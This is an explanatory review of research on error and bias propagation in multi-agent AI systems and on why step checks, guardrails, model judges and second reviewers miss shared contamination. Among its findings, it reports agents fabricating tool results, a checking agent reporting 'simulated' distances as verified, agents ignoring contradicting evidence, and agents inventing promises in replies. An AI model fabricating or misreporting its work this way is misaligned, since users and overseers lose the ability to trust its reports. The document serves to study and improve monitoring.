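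Suppose an agent sends the message "buy from B" whenever it thinks B is probably the better supplier. Half the time it puts the probability at 55% and half the time at 95%, and both figures are accurate. A recipient who knows this but sees only the message can do no better than assume 75% every time. It will therefore rely too much on the message when the probability is 55% and too little when it is 95%.

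If messages omit their sources, a recipient also can't tell whether two of them are based on the same evidence, so it may count one note twice, as can happen with stored records. If a message doesn't list the alternatives the sender considered, the recipient can't see which ones the sender overlooked. A buyer might have asked about supplier B if the agent had written in its email that it checked only A.

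Adding a confidence score would restore some of this information. But Shi and colleagues point out that a single number doesn't show why a decision is doubtful, and the remedy depends on the reason. For example, an agent should ask the user about an ambiguous request, but search again if its search results are weak.

Researchers have proposed sending part of a model's internal state along with the text of its messages. In a small test, Qwen-1.5B repeatedly answered each question from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The researchers grouped the answers by meaning and used the spread across groups to label how uncertain the model was. Signals from the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes while processing text, predicted these labels better than the answer alone, a confidence score or a written statement of doubt.

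This method requires access to the sender's internal state, which may rule out systems that combine models from different companies. It also offers little protection against a biased context. If the note about supplier A leads every run to the same conclusion, the answers don't vary, so the agent has no uncertainty to report. An honest report of its confidence would then make the warning more persuasive but no more accurate.

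Even when doubt reaches the recipient, its meaning can change along the way. Xia and colleagues give the example of an employee who asks an assistant whether she can approve a laptop purchase for a contractor. The system finds the rules for employees but little about contractors. Inside the system, low confidence refers to the draft answer, and the software uses it to decide what to do next. The employee sees a warning about the missing rules, meant to send her to a human reviewer.

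That change is deliberate and useful, but other changes could mislead people. In the purchasing example, the agent might attach "67%" to the claim that A is worse than B. A buyer could read this as a 67% chance that A's next delivery will be late, when the actual rate is 2%.

### Bias cascade and bias snowball

Forensic scientists face a similar problem because police, laboratories and prosecutors pass findings to one another. In *Biased and Biasing*, Dror (2025) distinguishes two ways bias spreads between them, extending an idea from earlier forensic research to the whole justice system.

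In a bias cascade, the same biasing information reaches and affects several people. For example, a crime scene investigator who knows about a suspect's criminal record may mention it to the fingerprint examiner. In a bias snowball, each person affected also adds a biased judgement, which influences the next person. The table applies this distinction to the warning about supplier A.

| Recipient | Bias cascade | Bias snowball |
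|---|---|---|
| Buyer | The warning | The warning |
| Planning agent | The warning | The warning and the buyer's decision to avoid A |
| Finance agent | The warning | The warning, the buyer's decision and a plan that leaves A out |

Dror gives the example of a DNA examiner who knows that an eyewitness has identified the suspect. If this influences how she interprets an unclear sample, the court counts the eyewitness's account twice, once through the testimony and again through the DNA result. Later stages can also influence earlier ones, as when prosecutors press a laboratory to reconsider or reword a report. A bias snowball is harder to undo than a bias cascade, because correcting the original information doesn't reverse the judgements people have added to it.

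Researchers have seldom studied how bias moves through a whole investigation, so Dror's argument relies largely on individual cases and on experiments with one kind of decision-maker at a time. Tracing bias through agents' work is easier, because the records can preserve every message.

### How errors moved through 95 failed runs

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced errors through 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Of these, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection of failures on question-answering tasks, and seven from a second collection. For each run, an annotator looked for the earliest mistake that contributed to the failure, then followed its effects.

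In the Who&When runs, the median error occurred 18% of the way through. The median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run's length. Across all 95 runs, 42% of the errors were wrong decisions made with adequate information, and 26% were fabrications, such as a lookup result the agent never obtained.

Commonly, one agent formed a mistaken belief and sent it to another agent, and that agent or a later one acted on it. Sometimes the error began in the message itself. In ten runs, a manager agent gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the task, so the agents that produced the answer never saw the real question.

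In 72% of the runs, an observation or message had contradicted the error before the failure. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on this evidence. Usually an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and continued anyway. One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

Agents or tools flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agents made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief, so the same problem returned in a different form.

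A language model, Claude, did all the annotation, with a separate instance reading each run in full. The researchers did not measure how far human annotators would agree with it, but they compared its results with Who&When's human labels, which mark the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. The starting point Claude identified matched the human label in 45% of the 88 runs and was within one step of it in 59%. It was earlier in 37 runs and later in 11. An earlier starting point doesn't necessarily mean disagreement, because an error can enter a plan well before the step that makes failure certain.

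This comparison tests where the errors began, not Claude's judgements about contradicting evidence, which produced the 72% and 88% figures. The sample also contained only failed runs, and a run is more likely to succeed if the agent notices contradicting evidence and corrects the error. The 88% figure therefore probably overstates how often agents ignore such evidence in general.

### A model of propagation through a network

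How far an error spreads depends on how each agent responds to it and on which agents read one another's messages. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) combine these factors in a model called REPA. They start with pairs of runs, one with an inserted error and one without. A language model compares the two versions of each agent's input and output and gives the difference a score from 0 to 1 for each of four kinds of error, including factual mistakes and invented claims.

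The researchers use these scores to estimate how strongly the original source and other agents' messages affect each agent's input, and how strongly that input affects the agent's output. They then combine the estimates along the routes messages take through the system to predict the change in the final answer, without looking at the messages in the new run.

In symbols, let f be the list of changes in everything an agent receives. The changes in its assembled input and in its output are approximately

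x_in = A f

x_out = M x_in.

A and M are tables of weights, none of them negative, which the researchers fit to the paired runs. Together they give the weight of each link, meaning how much a change in one agent's output alters the next agent's output. Let W contain all the link weights, and let d be the changes that come from agents reading the flawed source directly. The predicted changes in all the agents' outputs are then

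x = d + W x = d + W d + W² d + …

The term d covers direct reading, W d covers effects that arrive through one message, and W² d covers effects that arrive through two. In the model, each call to an agent is a separate point in the network, so even a workflow with feedback becomes a finite sequence and the sum has a finite number of terms.

A small example with invented weights shows how this works. Suppose there is only one kind of error and three agents, with agent 3 writing the final answer. The link weights are 0.5 from agent 1 to agent 2, 0.3 from 1 to 3, and 0.4 from 2 to 3. Only agent 1 reads the note about supplier A, which changes its output by 0.6. Agent 2's output then changes by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and agent 3's by

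0.3 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.30.

Now suppose agents 2 and 3 read the note too, and that this alone would change each of their outputs by 0.2. Agent 2's total change rises to 0.5, and agent 3's becomes

0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.58.

The note's effect on the final answer has nearly doubled, although every agent responds to messages exactly as before.

Yu and colleagues found an even larger difference when they inserted factual errors into HotpotQA questions. They tested three Qwen models in six arrangements of agents. When every agent that read the shared input received the same error, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. Part of the larger drop may have occurred because the agent that wrote the final answer read the error itself, rather than picking it up from other agents' messages.

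The effect also depended on how the agents were arranged. With Qwen2.5-14B, a shared error cut accuracy from 38% to 8% in a mesh, a network with many links between agents. In a workflow built around rounds of feedback, accuracy fell only from 34% to 28%.

The researchers compared REPA's predictions with those of a direct regression, which estimated the change in the final answer from the change in the source without modelling the agents in between. A rank correlation of 1 would mean a method had put the test conditions in exactly the right order, from least to most affected.

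| Model | Rank correlation: regression | Rank correlation: REPA | Average error: regression | Average error: REPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

REPA was much better at ranking the conditions but only slightly better at predicting the size of the change. An average error of more than 0.2 is large on a scale from 0 to 1. The model is therefore more useful for identifying which systems are most vulnerable than for predicting how much damage a particular error will do.

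The measurements are uncertain because they depend on a language model's scores. The researchers checked their chosen scorer against two stronger models, and agreement was 0.87 for factual errors and 0.60 for invented claims, where 1 is perfect. But this check did not cover the older scoring method used for the predictions in the table.

REPA is also limited, particularly for studying bias, because its scores measure how much a text changed but not in which direction, and its weights can't be negative. If one message exaggerated A's faults and another exaggerated A's strengths, the model would add their effects together, even though they might cancel out in practice.

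The same approach can help locate a fault. Yu and colleagues disabled one agent's function and measured how much each agent's performance declined. From each decline, they subtracted the part that the agents feeding into it could explain:

unexplained decline = own decline − weighted declines of the agents before it.

The agent whose work looks worst may simply have received poor material. One method identified the agent with the largest unexplained decline as the suspect. It correctly picked out the disabled agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for a method based only on each agent's own change.

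### When errors grow and when they shrink

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) tracked unsupported claims as agents revised an answer one after another. They call any such chain a cascade, even when errors shrink along it. They ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three on ten topics, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and all the earlier answers. The researchers split each answer into separate claims and scored them for hallucination, with a higher score meaning less support from reference facts. A language model served as an additional judge.

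| Chain | Hallucination score, first → last agent | Factual accuracy, first → last agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 0.413 → 0.345 | 0.795 → 0.790 |
| Three agents | 0.422 → 0.272 | 0.789 → 0.769 |

Unsupported content shrank, but accuracy also fell slightly. When the researchers followed individual claims from one agent to the next, 54.6% of the transitions corrected or weakened a false claim, and 7.3% made one worse. In another 15.2%, an agent deleted a claim or overcorrected, distorting or needlessly removing something true. A hallucination score can therefore improve partly because the answer leaves things out.

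The improvement may also have come from differences between the models. GPT-5.3's average score equals the average for the first position across all chains, and LLaMA-3-70B's equals the average for the third, which implies that GPT-5.3 always answered first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA third. LLaMA might have produced fewer unsupported claims even without seeing the earlier answers. A separate comparison suggests that revision itself helps somewhat, since a model that revised its own answer scored 0.371, compared with 0.418 for a single unrevised answer.

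Jamshidi and colleagues describe the process with a simple equation. Leaving out random variation, the error score after agent i is

hᵢ = α hᵢ₋₁ + δ.

Here α is the share of the previous step's error that carries over, and δ is the error that the original prompt adds at each step. If α is between 0 and 1, the score settles at δ/(1 − α).

If α is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the score settles at 0.2. A chain that starts at 0.4 improves to 0.3 and then 0.25, while one that starts at 0.05 worsens to 0.125 and then about 0.16. The same agents can reduce a large error and increase a small one. The researchers call a chain stable when α is below 1, but a stable chain can still settle at a high level of error if the prompt is poor.

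The equation can also express Dror's distinction between a bias cascade and a bias snowball. When α is 1 and δ is 0, each agent passes on the error unchanged, as in a cascade. If δ is above 0 instead, the error grows at every step until it reaches the top of the scale, as in a snowball.

As with stored memories, correction is easier when later agents have another source of information. Jamshidi and colleagues' agents always had the original question and could draw on what they had learned in training about well-known topics. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, when only one agent received the error, the others still had the input without it. But no model learns supplier A's delivery record in training. An agent that has only the email can't correct it, so α would probably be close to 1.

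Both studies measured factual errors and related faults in content, and neither tested whether prejudice against a group of people grows along a chain. Such prejudice may be harder to correct, because an agent can compare a wrong date with what it knows, but a remark that a job applicant is "not a good fit" may contain no claim that the agent can check.

### When people act on the message

People can also interpret evidence differently after learning someone else's conclusion. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early study in which fingerprint examiners looked again at prints they had already judged. The researchers led them to believe that the suspect either had confessed or had a verified alibi. The examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites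 a review by Cooper and Meterko that found evidence of confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines.

A buyer who has read the warning might likewise treat a late delivery from A as part of a pattern and the same delay from B as bad luck. She would then have what looks like her own evidence for the warning. But the forensic studies did not involve messages from AI agents, and buyers might trust such a message more or less than one from a colleague. Dror says it is a common fallacy that using technology by itself protects against bias. A buyer who believes this may take the agent's email more seriously than she would have taken the original note.

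The apparent author of a message may not have written it. Wang and colleagues searched all 58 Who&When runs of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent coordinates several others. In 26 of them, a content filter rejected a request from the coordinating agent, and the run crashed. In 25 of those runs, the surrounding software then printed a "FINAL ANSWER" that no agent had written. Human annotators attributed 21 of these failures to an agent other than the coordinator, most often the one that browsed the web.

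## Why checks on single steps can miss a shared bias

Suppose the manufacturer checks everything the purchasing agent does. Software confirms that each query runs and each record has the right format. Automated tests cover the reorder script, and a second model reviews the email before it goes out. These are step checks, which judge one action at a time. All of them could work as intended and still miss the unfounded judgement about supplier A.

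### The argument

The argument has three premises:

1. A step check judges an action against the context the agent had at that step.
2. The flaw is in that context.
3. The action is coherent with the flawed context.

The action therefore passes the check. If the same flaw underlies the next step, that action passes too, and so on to the end of the task. A flaw that underlies several steps, or both a step and its check, is called shared contamination.

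In the notation used earlier, the model maps a context c to an action a = T(c). The check tests whether the action is reasonable given c. A capable agent usually acts reasonably given its context, so its actions will usually pass, whether or not c is sound. To catch a flaw in c, a check would have to examine c itself or compare the action with o, the state of the outside world.

Some real checks fit the first premise closely. In *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing model judges, the judge of each step receives the agent's output and the information the agent had when it took that step, but nothing from later steps and no verdicts on earlier ones. A check that runs while the agent is still working also can't use later steps, because they haven't happened yet.

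### An audit of the purchasing agent

The table applies a plausible step check to each of the agent's actions.

| Action | Step check | What the check compares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query on supplier A | Did the query run, and is the count right? | The count and the delivery database | Pass: A has 40 late deliveries |
| Changed reorder script | Do the tests pass? | The script's output and the new rule | Pass: orders go to B first |
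| Entry in the supplier table | Does the record fit the schema? | The entry and the list of allowed ratings | Pass: "high risk" is an allowed rating |
| Email to the buyers | Does the email match the record? | The email and the supplier table | Pass: both call A a high risk |

Nobody compared the two suppliers' late rates. One more query would have shown that both are 2%, but no check on a single action requires that query. The query on A can leave out B because one query doesn't have to answer the whole question, and the later checks don't cover deliveries.

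When the agent writes the "high risk" flag, the audit checks only its format. The audit then uses the flag as the standard for judging the agent's email, so a rating that nobody has verified becomes the reason to approve the email.

The passing tests add little assurance, because a test covers only what its author thought to require. Bai and colleagues found 170 security weaknesses in code that had passed its functionality tests for the same reason.

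### What ten checks add up to

A firm might hope that many weak checks add up to a strong one. Suppose a flaw passes through ten steps, each with its own check, and each check catches 30% of flaws. If the checks miss flaws independently of one another, the probability that all ten miss a given flaw is

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028, or 2.8%.

If all ten checks catch exactly the same flaws, the last nine add nothing, and 70% of flaws still get through.

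The argument above suggests something in between. Suppose half of all flaws are invisible to every check, and each check independently catches 60% of the rest. Each check still catches 30% of flaws overall, but the probability that all ten miss is

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.50.

The table shows the percentage of flaws that get past every check in each case.

| Number of checks | Independent misses | Half of flaws invisible | Identical misses |
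|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | 49 | 58 | 70 |
| 5 | 17 | 51 | 70 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 50 | 70 |

The first row is the same in all three cases, so a firm can't find out which case it is in by measuring each check on its own. It has to run at least two checks on the same flaws and count how often they miss the same one. The next section covers such counts for pairs of reviewers.

More generally, let q be the probability that one check catches a particular flaw, which varies from flaw to flaw. If the checks are independent for any one flaw, the share of flaws that gets past n of them is the average of (1 − q)ⁿ. By Jensen's inequality, this is at least as high as it would be if every flaw had the average q. As n grows, it approaches the share of flaws for which q is zero, which no number of checks of the same kind can catch.

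Checks that overlap less than independent ones can catch more flaws together. If four checks each caught 30% of flaws, with as little overlap as possible, together they could catch every flaw. The value of adding a check depends on how many flaws it catches that the others miss, which depends on what it reads and what it looks for.

### What a check has to see

A check can detect a flaw only if the flaw changes something the check reads. Mohammadi (2026) tested this in *trajectory-judge* with a simulated customer-support desk. A scripted agent verified the customer, looked up the order, read the refund policy, confirmed that the customer was eligible, paid or escalated the refund, and replied. Mohammadi made 100 correct runs and 300 runs with one inserted fault each, divided equally among six types. Four of these types left the agent's final reply unchanged, including one in which the agent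 paid a refund without checking eligibility.

A small model, Qwen2.5-14B, judged the runs from only the customer's request and the agent's reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on which of those four types of fault they had. It flagged the matching correct runs exactly as often, because it read the same text for both. When Mohammadi repeated the test with newer software for running the model, the rates fell to between 20% and 26%, even though the judge's input had not changed.

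The same model did far better when it could read every step and was told to check each one against the written procedure. It flagged all 200 faults of these four types and none of the 100 correct runs. Step checks can therefore work very well when a fault breaks a known rule in a step the checker can see.

This result suggests that the firm could require the purchasing agent to compare late rates before rating a supplier. A step check could then find the missing query on B as a breach of that rule. But such rules can be too rigid. Mohammadi wrote one that required the support agent to make its tool calls in a fixed sequence. On the scripted runs, it caught all 50 faults in which the agent looked up the order a second time instead of reading the policy, and it raised no false alarms. But when a model controlled the agent, the rule also flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the other rules had passed.

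The judge was much worse at catching a fifth type of fault, in which the agent did everything correctly but added an invented promise to its reply. One such reply claimed that the agent had cancelled a subscription, although nothing in the run mentioned one. Of the four invented sentences, the judge flagged one all eight times it appeared, but flagged the other three in only one of 42 runs. It could read every step, so it had the evidence it needed. In 11 of the 41 runs it missed, it mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it.

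Repeating the check hardly helped. Mohammadi sampled three verdicts per run and took the majority, which missed 42 of the 50 invented promises. In 32 of those 42 cases, all three samples missed the promise, so no rule for combining their verdicts could have caught it.

The judge's instructions also mattered. When the judge could read every step but was told to report a fault only if the reply gave a reason to, it missed some of the faults it had caught when told to check each step. For faults that left the reply unchanged, it flagged the faulty runs at a rate 69 percentage points higher than the matching correct runs, compared with 100 points when told to check each step. Similarly, a reviewer of the purchasing agent's email might miss the problem if asked to compare the email with the supplier table, but find it if asked what evidence supports the rating.

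These results come from one simulated desk and one small model. A second, even smaller model flagged nearly every run, faulty or not. Inserted faults may also be easier to find than real ones. Qwen2.5-14B caught 44 of 50 inserted cases in which the agent stopped too early, but only 6 of 13 cases that arose naturally when the same model controlled the agent.

Mohammadi's comparison also shows where the argument about step checks is too strong. In the first purchasing session, the flaw is visible because the note about supplier A is in the context, and a reviewer who reads it could ask where the claim comes from. The three premises lead to a pass only if the reviewer takes the context as given.

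In the second session, by contrast, the supplier table shows the rating but not the reason for it. A reviewer who sees only that session is in the same position as the judge that saw only the customer's request and the reply, and can't tell a sound rating from an unsound one any better than chance.

### Checks that consult the world

Many checks also use information from outside the agent's context. A test runs the code, a payment system rejects an invalid account number, and a reviewer can repeat a query. These checks can catch a false count or a program that crashes, whatever the agent believes.

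But a biased context can also determine what such a check tests. If a reviewer repeats the agent's query on supplier A, the database returns 40 late deliveries again, because that number is correct. If the agent writes the tests for its own script, they may require orders to go to B first. Both checks use real results, but neither compares A with B. Hidden tests and other checks that the agent's context did not shape avoid this problem, and a later section covers them.

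Simple limits on plausible values can also stop some contamination as it enters. *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* (Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra, 2026) describes a program that misreads the merged headings of a financial table. An agent then takes figures from the wrong columns and calculates growth that exceeds the company's total revenue. A check on the headings, or on the range of possible values, would have rejected the table before any agent used it. But no such limit would reject 40 late deliveries in 2,000 orders, because that number is ordinary.

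### Evidence that contradicts the flaw

The second premise is that the flaw is in the context, but the context may also contain evidence against it. Wang and colleagues found such evidence in 72% of the failed runs they studied, although agents seldom acted on it. A step check that read the same material could have used that evidence even when the agent did not.

Timing limits how much this helps. *SSCBench* (2026), which examines how researchers test agents by inserting errors, distinguishes three cases. Later tool calls may reveal the facts, reveal them only after the error has influenced the agent's work, or never reveal them. A check that runs at the time of the error can't use evidence that arrives later. In the purchasing example, the evidence never arrives because the agent never looks up supplier B.

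Agents also notice some faults without any separate check. Wang and colleagues cite *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), in which agents flagged explicit tool errors in 91% of trials and plausible but wrong values in 59%. Even 59% is high compared with the financial-advice experiment, where no agent openly questioned whether its tools were reliable. One possible reason is that each run in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* contained only one fault, which altered the value a tool returned but not the underlying data, so another lookup could expose the error. In the financial-advice experiment, the false figures were consistent with one another and appeared at every turn.

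### When contamination changes an agent's behaviour

An agent that reads contaminated material may also behave oddly, which a monitor could detect even if each action looked reasonable. Mazhar and colleagues measured how often this happens, using 32 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. Each task came with at least one file, such as a spreadsheet, PDF, image or recording. A coordinating model chose which specialised agent worked next, and the agents shared their results in a common workspace.

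The researchers compared 614 pairs of runs, one clean and one contaminated, across GPT-5-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-235B. They mostly contaminated the material after software had extracted it from the files. For example, they swapped table columns, changed units, added mistakes typical of scanning software, or put a watermark on an image. They kept everything else the same in both runs.

To compare two runs, the researchers reduced each one to a sequence of events, called a trace. Each event records which agent the coordinator chose or which tool an agent called, and whether the call succeeded, but not the wording or the data. Trace divergence is the smallest number of events that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one trace into the other, divided by the length of the longer trace.

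Suppose a clean run has four events: plan, extract the table, analyse it, answer. The contaminated run has six: plan, extract, validate, extract again, analyse, answer. Two insertions turn the clean trace into the contaminated one, so the divergence is 2/6, or 0.33, and it begins at the third event. If the contaminated run had followed the original four events but got every number in the table wrong, the divergence would have been zero.

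Clean runs can differ, so the researchers repeated 20 tasks five times with clean input. The average divergence between these runs was only 0.05. They then classified each contaminated run by whether its path differed from the clean run's and whether its outcome did.

| | Outcome unchanged | Outcome changed |
|---|---|---|
| Path about the same | No visible effect: 4.5% | Silent corruption: 15.3% |
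| Path changed | Detour with recovery: 40.3% | Combined disruption: 39.9% |

In one case of silent corruption, a watermark covered an image containing fractions. The system called the same agents and tools in the same order as in the clean run, but its final list left out some of the fractions. In one detour, the researchers put stray symbols into a spreadsheet's number cells. The run grew from three steps to nine as the agents repeated calculations and checked facts, but it reached the same answer as the clean run.

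Contamination is therefore often visible in the path an agent takes. Of the runs with a changed outcome, 72% also took a different path. But the outcome changed less often in runs that left the clean path (about half) than in runs that stayed on it (77%), so an alarm triggered by contaminated runs changing course would have identified changed outcomes less well than chance. Agents that noticed a problem often worked around it, while those that noticed nothing carried on.

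All these runs had contaminated input, so the result doesn't mean that a monitor should ignore unusual paths. Where most input is clean, an unusual path may well indicate a contaminated file, but it doesn't show whether the agent has already dealt with the problem.

### Why guardrails miss the silent cases

A firm that runs an agent once has no clean run to compare it with. According to Mazhar and colleagues, common guardrails instead check for failed tools, repeated attempts, low confidence and high token use. Silent corruption can occur without triggering any of these checks. Runs with silent corruption used the same median number of tokens as clean runs, while runs that took a detour and recovered used 1.5 times as many. A strict token limit might therefore stop an agent that was correcting an error and let through one that had missed it.

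Cost also only weakly predicted whether the answer was right. Answers were incorrect in 76.2% of runs that cost less than 1.2 times as much as the clean run, and in 83.7% of runs that cost more than twice as much.

These figures also cast doubt on the word "recovery", which Mazhar and colleagues define as reaching the same outcome as the clean run, even if that outcome was wrong. At least a quarter of the detours with recovery, or about 10% of all runs, cost more than twice as much as the clean run. Only 16.3% of such expensive runs were correct, so if all of these recoveries had reached correct answers, expensive runs would have to make up at least 62% of the total. By the same reasoning, the cheapest quarter of the detours would require cheap runs to make up at least 42%. These shares add up to more than 100%, so some of the recoveries must have led back to a wrong answer.

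The 15.3% figure is uncertain because the repeated clean runs measure how much an agent's path varies by chance but not how much its answer varies, so some of the changed outcomes may be ordinary variation. The rates also differed between models. Detours with recovery made up 48.6% of runs with GPT-5-mini and 35.4% with Llama. The researchers warn that the exact shares depend on how they arranged the agents.

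They tested damaged and misread files, not slanted remarks, so the note about supplier A would be hard to place in their table. Without the note, the agent might have looked up both suppliers. If so, the note removed a query from the agent's path, which would count as combined disruption if the final decision also changed. But a monitor that tracks errors and resource use would have recorded only a short run that used few resources and in which every tool worked.

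*MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, uses a definition closer to what such a monitor observes. It counts a failure as silent if the system raises no explicit error, whatever path it took. About 75% of failures were silent, and many of these were complete, plausible answers with wrong facts. Under Mazhar and colleagues' narrower definition, which also requires the path to stay the same, only 28% of the runs with changed outcomes were silent.

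A similar pattern appears in *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), which analyses eight weeks of silent failures in an agent system in regular use. The operators' thousands of tests and hundreds of other checks prevented none of the new incidents but stopped 87% of them from happening again. The first result is weaker evidence than it seems, because any incident that a check prevented would not have been counted. The second is more informative, since it shows that people can often write a check for a flaw once they know about it. The best detector of problems was a person reading the system's output, and the longest-lasting failures arose between simple parts that each worked correctly.

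### Reviewing longer stretches

If the flaw lies between the steps, reviewing several steps together might reveal it. Researchers call the number of actions a reviewer judges at once the unit of verification. Someone who reviewed the whole first purchasing session could see that the agent rated supplier A without looking up any others, and that the script, the rating and the email all depend on a note with no source.

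But seeing more of the plan doesn't necessarily make a reviewer more accurate. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, found that model judges reviewing longer stretches of planned actions rejected more of them but were no better at telling good ones from bad.

*AgentProcessBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge the steps of tool-using agents, also found that models became worse at finding the first error as the record of a task got longer. This ability declined more than their ability to judge individual steps. The models also tended to overlook factual mistakes that were small or buried in long texts. The note about supplier A is a single line in one of several files, so a model reviewing the whole session could easily miss it.

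A longer review may therefore work better with a specific task, such as listing every claim about a supplier and the evidence behind it, than with a general request to find mistakes. The entry for supplier A would contain a note without a source and a late rate with nothing to compare it to. In the second session, where the only evidence is the rating itself, this would help only if the reviewer could also read the first session's record.

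## How independent a second reviewer is

If a firm doubts the purchasing agent's work, it can ask for a second opinion. How much that opinion adds depends on what the reviewer shares with the agent. The reviewer can see the same conversation, which includes the agent's reasoning and drafts. It can also receive the same input documents, which are files, records and earlier verdicts. Finally, the two can share a model or its training. Two copies of one model have the same weights, and even different models may have learned similar habits from similar data.

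The table shows four possible reviewers of the "high risk" rating for supplier A.

| Reviewer | Shared with the author | What the reviewer could do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, in the same session | Conversation, documents, model | Reconsider its own reasoning |
| The same model, in a new session with the same files | Documents, model | Ask what supports the note, without a conclusion to defend |
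| A different model with the same files | Documents, perhaps some training | Weigh the note differently |
| The same model, in a new session with both suppliers' delivery records and no note | Model | Calculate that both late rates are 2% |

For this flaw, giving the second reviewer different documents helps most, because any competent model can compare two rates. If the author had misread a chart, using a different model as the reviewer might help more.

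### A new conversation

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested the effect of moving a review to a new session. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artifacts: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each received five planted errors, such as a wrong fact, a contradiction or a missing function. The same model then reviewed every artifact three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 360 reviews.

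In the table, precision is the share of reported problems that matched a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors the review found. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high. All figures are percentages.

| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, artifact only | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Same session, one review | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| New session, artifact and original request | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
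| Same session, second review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |

A review in a new session did clearly better than a second review in the old one (p = 0.004). It did only slightly better than a single review in the old session, and that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.26).

The first version of the paper reported a significant lead there too. Song later found that in one of the three same-session runs, 92% of the problem descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so they might not have been the model's own output. Without that run, the difference was no longer significant. The new session's F1 also varied widely, at 37.2 in the first run and 25.0 and 23.7 in the others.

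The reviewer in the old session could see the original request as well as the conversation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the conversation. The reviewer doing a second pass could also see its first review, which gave it more earlier text that could influence it. Measured precision may be too low throughout, because real errors that nobody had planted counted as false alarms.

A new session may help because it presents the work as someone else's. Song cites a study by Tsui (2026) of 14 open-source models, which on average failed to correct 64.5% of errors in their own output that they could correct when the same errors came from outside. But Song's results suggest that a new session does only slightly better than one careful look in the old session.

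### The same documents

A reviewer in a new session still depends on the material it receives. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) tested this with tasks that a simulated user reveals piece by piece, so an assistant can commit to a wrong reading early. Before the assistant's final answer, a separate model call extracted a specification of the task from the conversation. Another call compared the assistant's earlier work with that specification, and the assistant then received the analysis.

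The extractor normally read only the user's messages. The researchers also let it read the assistant's messages, and measured the percentage of final answers that were correct.

| What the extractor read | Mathematics | Code | Databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's messages only | 80 | 53 | 32 |
| The user's and the assistant's messages | 40 | 11 | 8 |
| Nothing (no analysis) | 60 | 16 | 4 |

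On mathematics and code, the assistant did worse with a review that began from its own messages than with no review. The extractor's specification repeated the assistant's misreading, and the next call used that specification as its standard. Telling the extractor to rely only on what the user had said did not eliminate the problem, so the researchers removed the assistant's messages from its input.

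These are single trials on roughly 20 to 25 problems per task, and the researchers chose problems that the model usually failed when it had the full conversation. On mathematics, the analysis may also have helped by solving the problem, since 47% of the analyses in a larger set of runs contained the answer.

Summarising the conversation first did not help. A model told to summarise it faithfully, but not to look for errors, flagged no mistakes by the assistant in any of 340 summaries. Removing everything the assistant wrote can also discard needed information. In a customer-service test where the results of tool calls appeared only in the assistant's messages, this cut the success rate from 68–79% to zero. Similarly, a reviewer of the purchasing agent would need the delivery records the agent retrieved, but not its opinion of supplier A.

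An earlier verdict can influence a reviewer even when it contains no reasoning. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, where 4 was good enough to accept. In one condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave its attempt number and a previous score. They picked that score at random from values below 4, so it contained no information about the text.

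Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when this information was present. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average score fell by 0.71 points and its acceptance rate by 22 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, the drops were 0.41 points and 14 percentage points, while Llama 3.1 8B hardly changed. The effect was weakest for code review, at 0.05 points on average. Because the attempt number and the score appeared together, the experiment can't isolate the score's influence. In selected models examined more closely, including the information mattered more than the score's value, most clearly for GPT-4.1.

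The researchers also used classification data from a company, with human labels as the standard. Showing a previous label blocked 48% of the corrections to wrong labels and changed 10.18% of correct judgements to the wrong label shown. In the scoring task, neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to ignore the earlier information reduced the total effect.

The judges did not know that the earlier scores were random. A real earlier score would usually be some evidence of quality, so giving it weight can be reasonable. But the second score then partly repeats the first, and a firm that averages the two counts the first opinion more than once. A reviewer that submits its verdict before seeing anyone else's avoids this.

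### The same model

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that using the same model to write and review an answer had a strong effect even when the reviewer didn't share the writer's conversation. The study tested six fairly small open-weight models on questions about medical images from five datasets. Each model judged wrong answers from all six, in a new session and without being told which model had written them.

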